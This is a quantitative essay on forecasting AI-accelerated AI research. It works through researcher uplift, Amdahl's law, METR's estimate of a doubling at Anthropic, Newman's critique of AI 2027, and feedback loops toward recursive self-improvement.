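The first separates software from training compute. Better software makes each chip do more, and the two together determine a model's abilities. Let a be the share of earlier progress that came from software. If training compute grows at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires software to improve m times as fast, where

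a × m + (1 − a) = 2, so m = 1 + 1/a

m is 2.5 if a is 2/3, as Greenblatt assumes, and 3 if a is 1/2. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3, to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and about how much of it comes from AI.

This step is fairly solid if the doubling is real, because METR ruled out faster growth in training compute. The share a is less certain and is particularly hard to measure if some software improvements work only on large models.

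The second step converts the speedup in software progress into an increase in researchers' labour. Cotra assumes the Cobb–Douglas form, with researchers' labour and experiment compute equally important. Software progress then grows as the square root of labour, so speeding it up by a factor of m takes m² times as much labour. For m between 2 and 3, the uplift is between 4 and 9.

The result here depends heavily on the exponent. The table uses a = 2/3 and shows the uplift needed for several values of overall progress, including METR's low and high figures. Greenblatt considers the exponents 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible.

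| Overall progress | Software progress (m) | Uplift needed, exponent 0.7 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 times | 1.45 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 2 times | 2.5 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21 |
| 3 times | 4 | 7.2 | 16 | 102 |

The Cobb–Douglas form also rules out a ceiling, because its σ is 1. If σ were 0.5 and experiment compute had stayed on its old trend, infinitely fast researchers could only double software progress, and overall progress could be at most 1.67 times as fast. Reaching m = 2.5 would require a σ above about 0.57. METR's estimate of 2 would therefore be evidence against strong complementarity between labour and experiment compute if we could be sure that experiment compute hadn't grown faster than usual, but METR's firm conclusion was about training compute. If experiment compute was 50% above its old trend, the uplift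 needed for m = 2.5 under Cobb–Douglas would fall from 6.3 to 4.2.

The estimated uplift also falls if other causes account for a fifth of the acceleration. Without AI, overall progress would then have been 1.2 times the old rate, which corresponds to software progress at 1.3 times its old rate. AI has to raise software progress from 1.3 to 2.5, a factor of 1.92, so the uplift is 1.92² = 3.7. Cotra's range of 4 to 9 includes a rough allowance for this, but its lower end better matches METR's central figures.

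### Harder ideas

The third step in Cotra's calculation raises the required uplift again, because improvements get harder to find. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring people and buying chips. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, but the number of people grows no faster than before, so the uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the required uplift after several months is perhaps 10, but says it could be substantially more or less.

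We can put numbers on this step. Suppose combined research effort used to grow by a factor G each year, and this was just enough to keep software progress steady. If software has improved m times as fast for t years, it is (m − 1)t years ahead of schedule. The work is now as hard as it would normally have been that much later, so the effort needed is m × G^((m−1)t) times what it would have been on the old trend. With equal weights on labour and compute, the uplift is the square of this:

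Uplift = (m × G^((m−1)t))²

With m = 2.5, half a year of faster progress puts software nine months ahead of schedule. The uplift needed is then about 8 if G is 1.2, 11.5 if G is 1.5, and about 18 if G is 2. After a full year, the uplift needed rises to 11, 21 and 50 for the same values of G.

So Cotra's 10 requires either a fairly low G or a short period of acceleration. A low G looks doubtful. According to the essay on slow corporations, compute for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. With an exponent of 0.5, compute alone would make G about 1.9, and half a year would then require an uplift of about 16. On the other hand, AI may have caused most of the acceleration only recently, and part of the increase in m came from other causes. These corrections have opposite effects, and METR's published figures are too rough to show which is larger.

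Cotra notes that the calculated uplift of 10 agrees surprisingly well with the 12 in Anthropic's polls. The agreement is less impressive because the polls probably don't measure L, the uplift in the formula. Cotra uses an uplift of 10 to mean that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and talking. Someone who clicks an emoji in a poll may be thinking only of how long the day's coding would have taken by hand. Because of this difference, a poll result of 6 or 20 would also have been easy to reconcile with the calculation.

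Greenblatt's formula implies that an uplift of 12 would make software progress 3.9 times as fast and overall progress nearly 3 times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. That is at the top of METR's range. The true uplift may therefore be well below 12, or the growing difficulty of finding ideas may already be offsetting some of it, as Cotra's third step implies.

An uplift of 10 is far above other estimates. Kwa's central estimate for coding agents was 2.5, based on code merged in the second quarter of 2026, and Greenblatt's 1.55 was a guess about a model from the spring. Newer models are better, and coding agents aren't the only kind of help, but a rise to 10 by October would be very fast. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either.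 Either the gains rose sharply in a few months, the earlier estimates were too low, or the acceleration METR measured is really less than 2. If it is 1.4, the figure when other developers' models are included, an uplift of 2.6 is enough at the start, which is consistent with Kwa's estimate and requires no sudden rise.

### Why 12 and 2 do not give the time share

It is tempting to put these figures into Amdahl's law. If AI makes researchers 12 times as fast and progress twice as fast, then

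p = (12/11) × (1/2) = 0.55

On this reading, 55% of the time spent on AI research before researchers used AI went to work that AI can speed up, and the rest, presumably experiments, goes no faster. The maximum overall speedup would be 2.2 times, and Anthropic would almost have reached it.

The arithmetic is right, but Amdahl's law relates the speedup of part of a project to the speedup of the whole, and neither number measures those. The 12 is people's impression of their own productivity, and it may include work they would never have done without AI. METR's 2 is the ratio of a benchmark index's slopes in two periods, and researchers already used some AI in the earlier one. Part of the slope also comes from larger training runs, which aren't a step in a research project. If we remove their contribution, as Greenblatt does, software progress is 2.5 times as fast and p rises to 0.65.

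Changing the inputs within the range of the estimates above moves p a long way:

| Overall speedup | p if s = 4 | p if s = 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 1.67 (the part of the doubling due to AI) | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 2 (METR's central figure) | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| 3 (METR's high figure) | 0.89 | 0.73 |

With Kwa's uplift of 2.5 and an overall speedup of 2, p would be 0.83. With Greenblatt's uplift of 1.55 and the same overall speedup, p would be more than 1, which is impossible because p is a fraction.

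Even exact values for both numbers wouldn't settle whether Amdahl's law is the right formula, because a power law fits them equally well (12^0.28 is about 2). If researchers became 100 times as fast, Amdahl's law with p = 0.55 would predict an overall speedup of 2.2, while the power law, which has no ceiling, would predict 3.6. METR's failure to find bottlenecks is weak evidence for the power law over Amdahl's law.

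The next measurement may not do much to distinguish Amdahl's law from the power law. If the uplift doubled from 12 to 24, Amdahl's law would predict an overall speedup of 2.1 and the power law 2.4, both well inside METR's range of 1.3 to 3. A more direct test would be to compare records of how long each step of similar projects took before and after researchers began using AI, because these would show whether the experiments still take as long as they used to.

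## Forecasting several years ahead as the slow part changes

A forecast covering several years needs a value of the inelastic share, 1−p, for each year, rather than the single value used so far. Suppose the inelastic part takes 40% of a project's original duration today and halves each year. The ceiling on speedup is then 2.5 now, 5 after one year, 10 after two and 20 after three. If the inelastic part stops shrinking at 5%, the ceiling stays at 20 however good AI gets at everything else.

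To calculate the overall speedup, let u(t) be the inelastic part's duration in year t as a fraction of the original duration, and let s(t) be the part speedup in that year:

S(t) = 1 / (u(t) + (1−u(t))/s(t))

This assumes that work leaving the inelastic part becomes elastic. If people stop doing it altogether, the speedup is somewhat larger.

| Year | Inelastic share of original duration | Ceiling | Overall speedup if s stays at 10 | Overall speedup if s starts at 10 and doubles each year |
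| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 20% | 5 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 10% | 10 | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 5% | 20 | 6.9 | 16.2 |
| 4, if still halving | 2.5% | 40 | 8.2 | 32.2 |
| 4, if stuck at 5% | 5% | 20 | 6.9 | 17.9 |

A team that records only how it currently spends its time could miss this change. In the last column, inelastic work takes 87% of the project's duration in year 0 and 81% in year 3, although the project has gone from 2 to 16 times its original speed. The team has to multiply the current share by the current duration, then divide by the original duration, to see that inelastic work has shrunk from 40% to 5% of that original duration.

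Two measurements of the slow part's share aren't enough to tell how it will change. If it falls from 40% to 20% in a year, it may halve again to 10%, which would put the ceiling on the overall speedup at 10x. It may instead fall another 20 points to zero, which would remove the ceiling. Or it may be approaching a floor of 15%, in which case it could be 16% next year and the ceiling would be about 6x.

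For a long research programme, we should add up each year's progress. Suppose a programme would take 20 years without AI and proceeds at the ceiling in the table. It completes 2.5 years' worth of work in the first year, 5 in the second and 10 in the third, and finishes about six weeks into the fourth. If the ceiling stayed at 2.5, it would take eight years. This calculation suits a programme of many short projects. It doesn't suit a single study that follows patients for ten years, which takes just as long even if later studies are faster.

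### What shrinks the inelastic part

The inelastic share shrinks as AI takes over more tasks. An eight-parameter model that Kwa published in METR's notes in February 2026 predicts that AI will have automated 99% of AI research and development by about 2032. If the inelastic share were 40% in 2026, it would have to fall by about 46% a year to reach 1% by then. But we made up the 40% figure, and the last 1% of tasks could take much more than 1% of the time.

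People may still have to do some of the work after the rest is automated. In Liang's model, for instance, the speedup is limited until people have nothing left to specify, check or correct, so the limit can rise for years without disappearing.

Buying more of whatever is scarce can also shrink the inelastic part. In our invented optimizer project, buying enough chips to eliminate the queue lowers the inelastic share from 55% to 35% and raises the ceiling from 1.8 to 2.9. The remaining 35% is the week-long training run, which more of the same chips can't shorten.

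To get further, the researchers have to redesign the work. If they can learn the same thing from a one-day run on a smaller model, the inelastic share falls to 5% and the ceiling rises to a 20-fold speedup. One reader of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* compared this with the invention of aircraft. Evolution needs millions of years to produce a better flyer, but people used other methods that gave results within years. An AI system might likewise avoid any method that requires months of experiments. Steve Newman, who wrote the essay, replied that discoveries made on small models might improve some aspects of large models but not other important aspects.

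The inelastic part can also grow. Newman expects AI research to expand into new activities as models become more complex. Teaching a model law or business planning, for example, may require new ways of producing data and judging answers, with help from experts in each field. If the existing inelastic work halves each year, but new inelastic work equal to 3% of the original duration is added each year, the share falls from 40% to 23% and then 14.5%, but never below 6%. The ceiling therefore never exceeds about 17, even if no single task resists automation.

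### Removing one bottleneck after another

Research may progress steadily even when AI speeds up individual processes enormously. As each process gets faster, it takes up a smaller share of the total time and another becomes the bottleneck, so research as a whole speeds up only a little at a time.

We can test this with a project made of ten equal parts. Each year, AI makes one more part ten times as fast.

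| Parts sped up | Duration, as % of original | Overall speedup | Gain from the latest part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 91% | 1.10 | 10% |
| 5 | 55% | 1.82 | 16% |
| 8 | 28% | 3.57 | 32% |
| 9 | 19% | 5.26 | 47% |
| 10 | 10% | 10 | 90% |

Progress is slow at first, as the argument predicts. Speeding up the last part yields a much larger gain than speeding up the first, because by then the last part takes up over half of the project's remaining time. Growth is steady only when averaged over many rounds. If AI makes each part another ten times as fast in the next decade, and again in the decade after, the project speeds up by an average of 26% a year.

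Growth also depends on the size of the bottlenecks and the order in which AI removes them. Suppose the parts take 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% of the time, and each year AI eliminates the largest one left. Research speed then doubles each year for three years. People tend to work on the largest bottleneck first, which should make growth smoother than in the ten-part example. But growth is perfectly steady only if each bottleneck takes the same fraction of the remaining time, which isn't guaranteed.

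Steady growth also requires that people can always remove the next bottleneck. If one of the ten equal parts never speeds up, the overall speedup can't exceed 10x, however much the other nine improve. A forecaster who extrapolates from past growth assumes that no such part exists or that it is still too small to matter.

### Newman's argument about AI 2027

Newman's essay applies this reasoning to AI 2027, a forecast in which AI research speeds up by a factor of thousands. In the forecast, AI passes through several milestones, each speeding up the research that leads to the next. A superhuman coder can do all the coding of the best engineer at an AI company, but faster and more cheaply. A superhuman AI researcher can do the same for research, and a superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at research than any person. Artificial superintelligence is much better than people at every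 cognitive task.

The argument has five premises:

1. Without AI's help, the later stages would take more than a century, so the forecast needs extremely large speedups.
2. AI research includes many kinds of work besides running experiments, such as cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety.
3. AI will learn to do some of this work much later than the rest.
4. Being excellent at one activity can't fully make up for being poor at another.
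5. Even a very small share of slow work rules out a speedup in the thousands.

In Newman's example of 200 activities, AI helps little with ten of them. If each of those ten makes up at least 0.1% of the work, the overall speedup can't exceed a factor of 100.

The table estimates how much that limit would delay the forecast. It applies the speedup at the start of each stage to the whole stage. In AI 2027, the speedups rise during each stage, so its times would be shorter than the table's.

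| Stage | Years without AI | Assumed speedup | Months at that speedup | Months if the ceiling is 100 | Months if the ceiling is 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 3.4 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 | 25 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 | 5 | 11 | 57 |
| Total | 117 | – | 22 | 29 | 77 |

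A ceiling of 100 adds only about seven months. A ceiling of 20 adds more than four and a half years. Newman's example therefore shows that a speedup of 2,000 is implausible if some work stays slow, but it leaves most of the forecast's short timeline intact. (The years without AI are median guesses, and Newman notes that adding medians isn't strictly valid.)

The forecasters had considered the objection and argued that even if carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all, AI could still more than double the pace of progress by choosing much better experiments. Newman accepted that this could happen to some extent but doubted the timing, because choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire long after it learns to carry them out.

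### The replies and what Newman conceded

Ryan Greenblatt changed Newman's mind by pointing out that each milestone is defined by AI's ability at the tasks it does worst. A superhuman AI researcher must match the best human researchers even at the tasks that would otherwise hold research back. If ten activities still depended on people, AI wouldn't have reached the milestone.

Another reply added that AI researchers would work faster as well as better. Suppose they are only as good as people at the ten difficult activities, but 30 times as fast. Those activities then take a thirtieth of their original 1%, and the ceiling rises from 100 to 3,000. Newman answered that speed doesn't help with work that requires good judgement if AI lacks it. Many fast AI researchers who choose poor experiments may be worth very little. This objection is a reason to expect the milestone to arrive later, but a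 superhuman researcher would, by definition, choose experiments well.

One reader suggested that Amdahl's law might even favour shorter timelines, since AI might be good at some critical part of research that takes people a long time because they are bad at it. Newman replied that the argument doesn't work in both directions, because the activities that AI can't speed up still set the limit. The reader had a point, but Amdahl's law already accounts for it. If people spend 90 years of a 100-year programme on something AI does instantly, then p is 0.9 and the remaining ten years limit the speedup to 10.

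A further reply narrowed the dispute with an example from pure mathematics. If there were a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all working 1,000 times as fast, mathematics would presumably go more than 1,000 times as fast, even though it includes many kinds of work. So having many kinds of work doesn't limit the speedup if AI can do all of them. Anyone arguing for a limit has to identify something outside the researchers' control, and in AI research the obvious candidate is computing power.

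The same reply guessed that better judgement could make experiments more than 100 times as useful per unit of compute. It assumed that the best employee at an AI company uses compute about 10 times as well as the median one. An AI system two such gaps above the best employee would use compute 10 × 10 = 100 times as well as that employee. But nobody has measured the factor of 10, and the returns to better judgement may diminish beyond the human range. The researchers Forethought interviewed gave estimates of the gain from better-designed experiments that ranged from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 5.

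In a follow-up, Newman withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. He considered moving the milestones later instead, because reaching them would require AI to be good at a wider range of work than he had thought. He still had doubts about how quickly AI would improve at messy, hard-to-grade tasks, and about whether the largest speedups were possible with roughly fixed supplies of compute, real-world data and human experts, though he admitted these doubts might rest on faulty intuition. He also wanted someone to list everything that goes into making a new model.

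Events since then have weakened the case against moderate speedups. AI 2027's forecasters expected AI to make software progress 1.05 to 1.6 times as fast once it had mastered RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and 5 times as fast with a superhuman coder. METR's central figures for Anthropic in October 2026 imply a speedup of about 1.9. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts this several months ahead of AI 2027's schedule. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) However, a speedup of 2 is little evidence about whether a speedup of 250 is possible, because the first only requires the inelastic share to be below 50%, while the second requires it to be below 0.4%.

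Newman suggested that researchers track what percentage of the activities in AI research go at least 1.1, 1.5 or 2 times as fast with AI. A modest speedup that spreads to more and more activities would be better evidence for AI 2027 than an enormous speedup in a few.

### When faster research produces better researchers

AI research differs from drug development because its product can help with the research. A better model speeds up researchers, who then produce the next model sooner.

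This feedback changes the example with ten bottlenecks. Suppose AI researchers need a year, at their original speed, to make each part of their own work ten times as fast. Each improvement takes less time as they speed up, so the first round of ten improvements takes six years instead of ten, the second seven months and the third three weeks. An unlimited number of rounds would fit into 6.6 years. But if each round requires ten times as much research as the one before, every round takes six years, and average growth is steady again. The outcome depends on whether research speeds up faster than the remaining problems get harder.

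Cunningham and colleagues model this with graphs in which arrows connect each quantity to the ones it affects. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which the affected quantity changes when the other rises by 1%. (This is different from the elasticity of substitution.) When arrows form a loop, the product of their elasticities is the strength of the feedback.

Suppose a 1% better model raises research effort by 0.8%, and 1% more research effort eventually makes models 0.5% better. The product is 0.4, so a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.4%, then 0.16%, and so on. These gains shrink toward zero and total 1%/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67%. If 1% more research effort instead made models 1.5% better, the product would be 1.2, and each improvement would lead to a larger one. These numbers are invented, but they show why a product of 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

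Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation with existing data and concluded that the feedback loops weren't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seemed to be strengthening. They published this version in September 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic. A doubling of the pace is consistent with their conclusion, because AI can make research twice as fast without each improvement causing an equally large one. They also allow that AI might get better at AI research benchmarks without improving as much at other valuable work. In that case, acceleration inside AI companies might have smaller effects elsewhere.

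Amdahl's law can weaken a feedback loop as it runs. With p = 0.9, a 1% gain in s raises the overall speed by 0.82% at s = 2 but by only 0.47% at s = 10. If the other elasticities in the loop multiply to 1.5, the product for the whole loop is 1.23 at s = 2, which is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The product drops below 1 when s passes 4.5, at which point research is 3.3 times as fast as it was at the start. The acceleration could therefore start and then fade. If the inelastic part shrinks as quickly as the elastic part, though, the feedback doesn't weaken in this way.

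The same can happen if research labour can only partly replace compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case equivalent to an elasticity of substitution, σ, of about 0.83. Software progress would then have a high ceiling of about 30 times its current speed, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers. Forethought quotes Epoch AI's argument that a software-driven acceleration would last only until compute became the bottleneck. Epoch AI added that it knew of no good estimate of how soon that would be.

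Coordination may set another limit. In an essay for Epoch AI, Trammell considers a future in which AI does all research, but only a limited amount can usefully be done in parallel. If better technology raises that limit at least as fast as research effort grows, the limit makes no difference. If the limit rises faster than technology in general but more slowly than research effort, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may make growth faster without making it explosive.

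Past data may also overstate how much software can improve without more compute, because some algorithms give large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a method that raises efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Someone who compares old and new algorithms only at today's scale might credit researchers with the full factor of 4, although much of the gain depended on having more chips. If compute stopped growing, similar gains would be harder to find. Davidson expects the error to be small because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs grow by much less than 100,000 times between measurements. He asks the companies to publish data that would settle the question.

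### Extrapolating from METR's assessment

Cotra asks what would follow if the acceleration at Anthropic compounded, with better models speeding up researchers more and more. If so, an extrapolation that Cotra calls naive gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra considers growing speedups a reasonable default expectation, but the extrapolation's starting point, a researcher uplift of about 10, is uncertain.

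The forecast depends mostly on how much AI must advance before the pace of progress doubles, and on whether that amount grows. Suppose AI progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and the pace doubles each time AI advances by what used to be two years' worth of progress. The next doubling takes a year, the one after takes six months, and the one after that takes three, so all future doublings happen within two years. If each doubling needs one year's worth of progress instead, they all happen within one year, and if each needs four years' worth, they happen within four. But if the next doubling needs two years' worth and each later one needs twice as much as the last, the pace doubles only once a year.

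We can't tell from METR's data which of these is right, because they show only about one doubling. A ceiling also might not show up this early. Even if the pace were capped at 20 times the old one, it would still go from 2 to 16 times in the first three doublings, as it would without a ceiling.

METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident. It also thinks the pace could accelerate further by default, as Sam McCandlish of Anthropic noted in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced. The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon." This offers a little support, more for the first year of Cotra's extrapolation than for any forecast for 2028 or 2029, because a shortage that would matter only at 10 or 20 times the old pace might not yet be noticeable at twice the old pace.

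Others expect rising costs to slow AI progress. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress costs more than the last. They conclude from a model of recursive self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In contrast, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in 2026. He expects persistent AI researchers to find many easy improvements that people have missed. The comparison is weaker for ideas that researchers can test only with long training runs, which mathematics doesn't need.

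*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions sceptics who think Anthropic's progress comes from even faster growth in compute spending. METR ruled this out for training compute. But training compute has still kept growing, and a forecast for several years ahead must account for whether companies can keep paying for that growth. Under Greenblatt's formula, larger training runs supplied a third of progress at the old pace. If training compute stopped growing while software continued to improve at 2.5 times its old rate, overall progress would fall from 2 times the old pace to 1.67 times.
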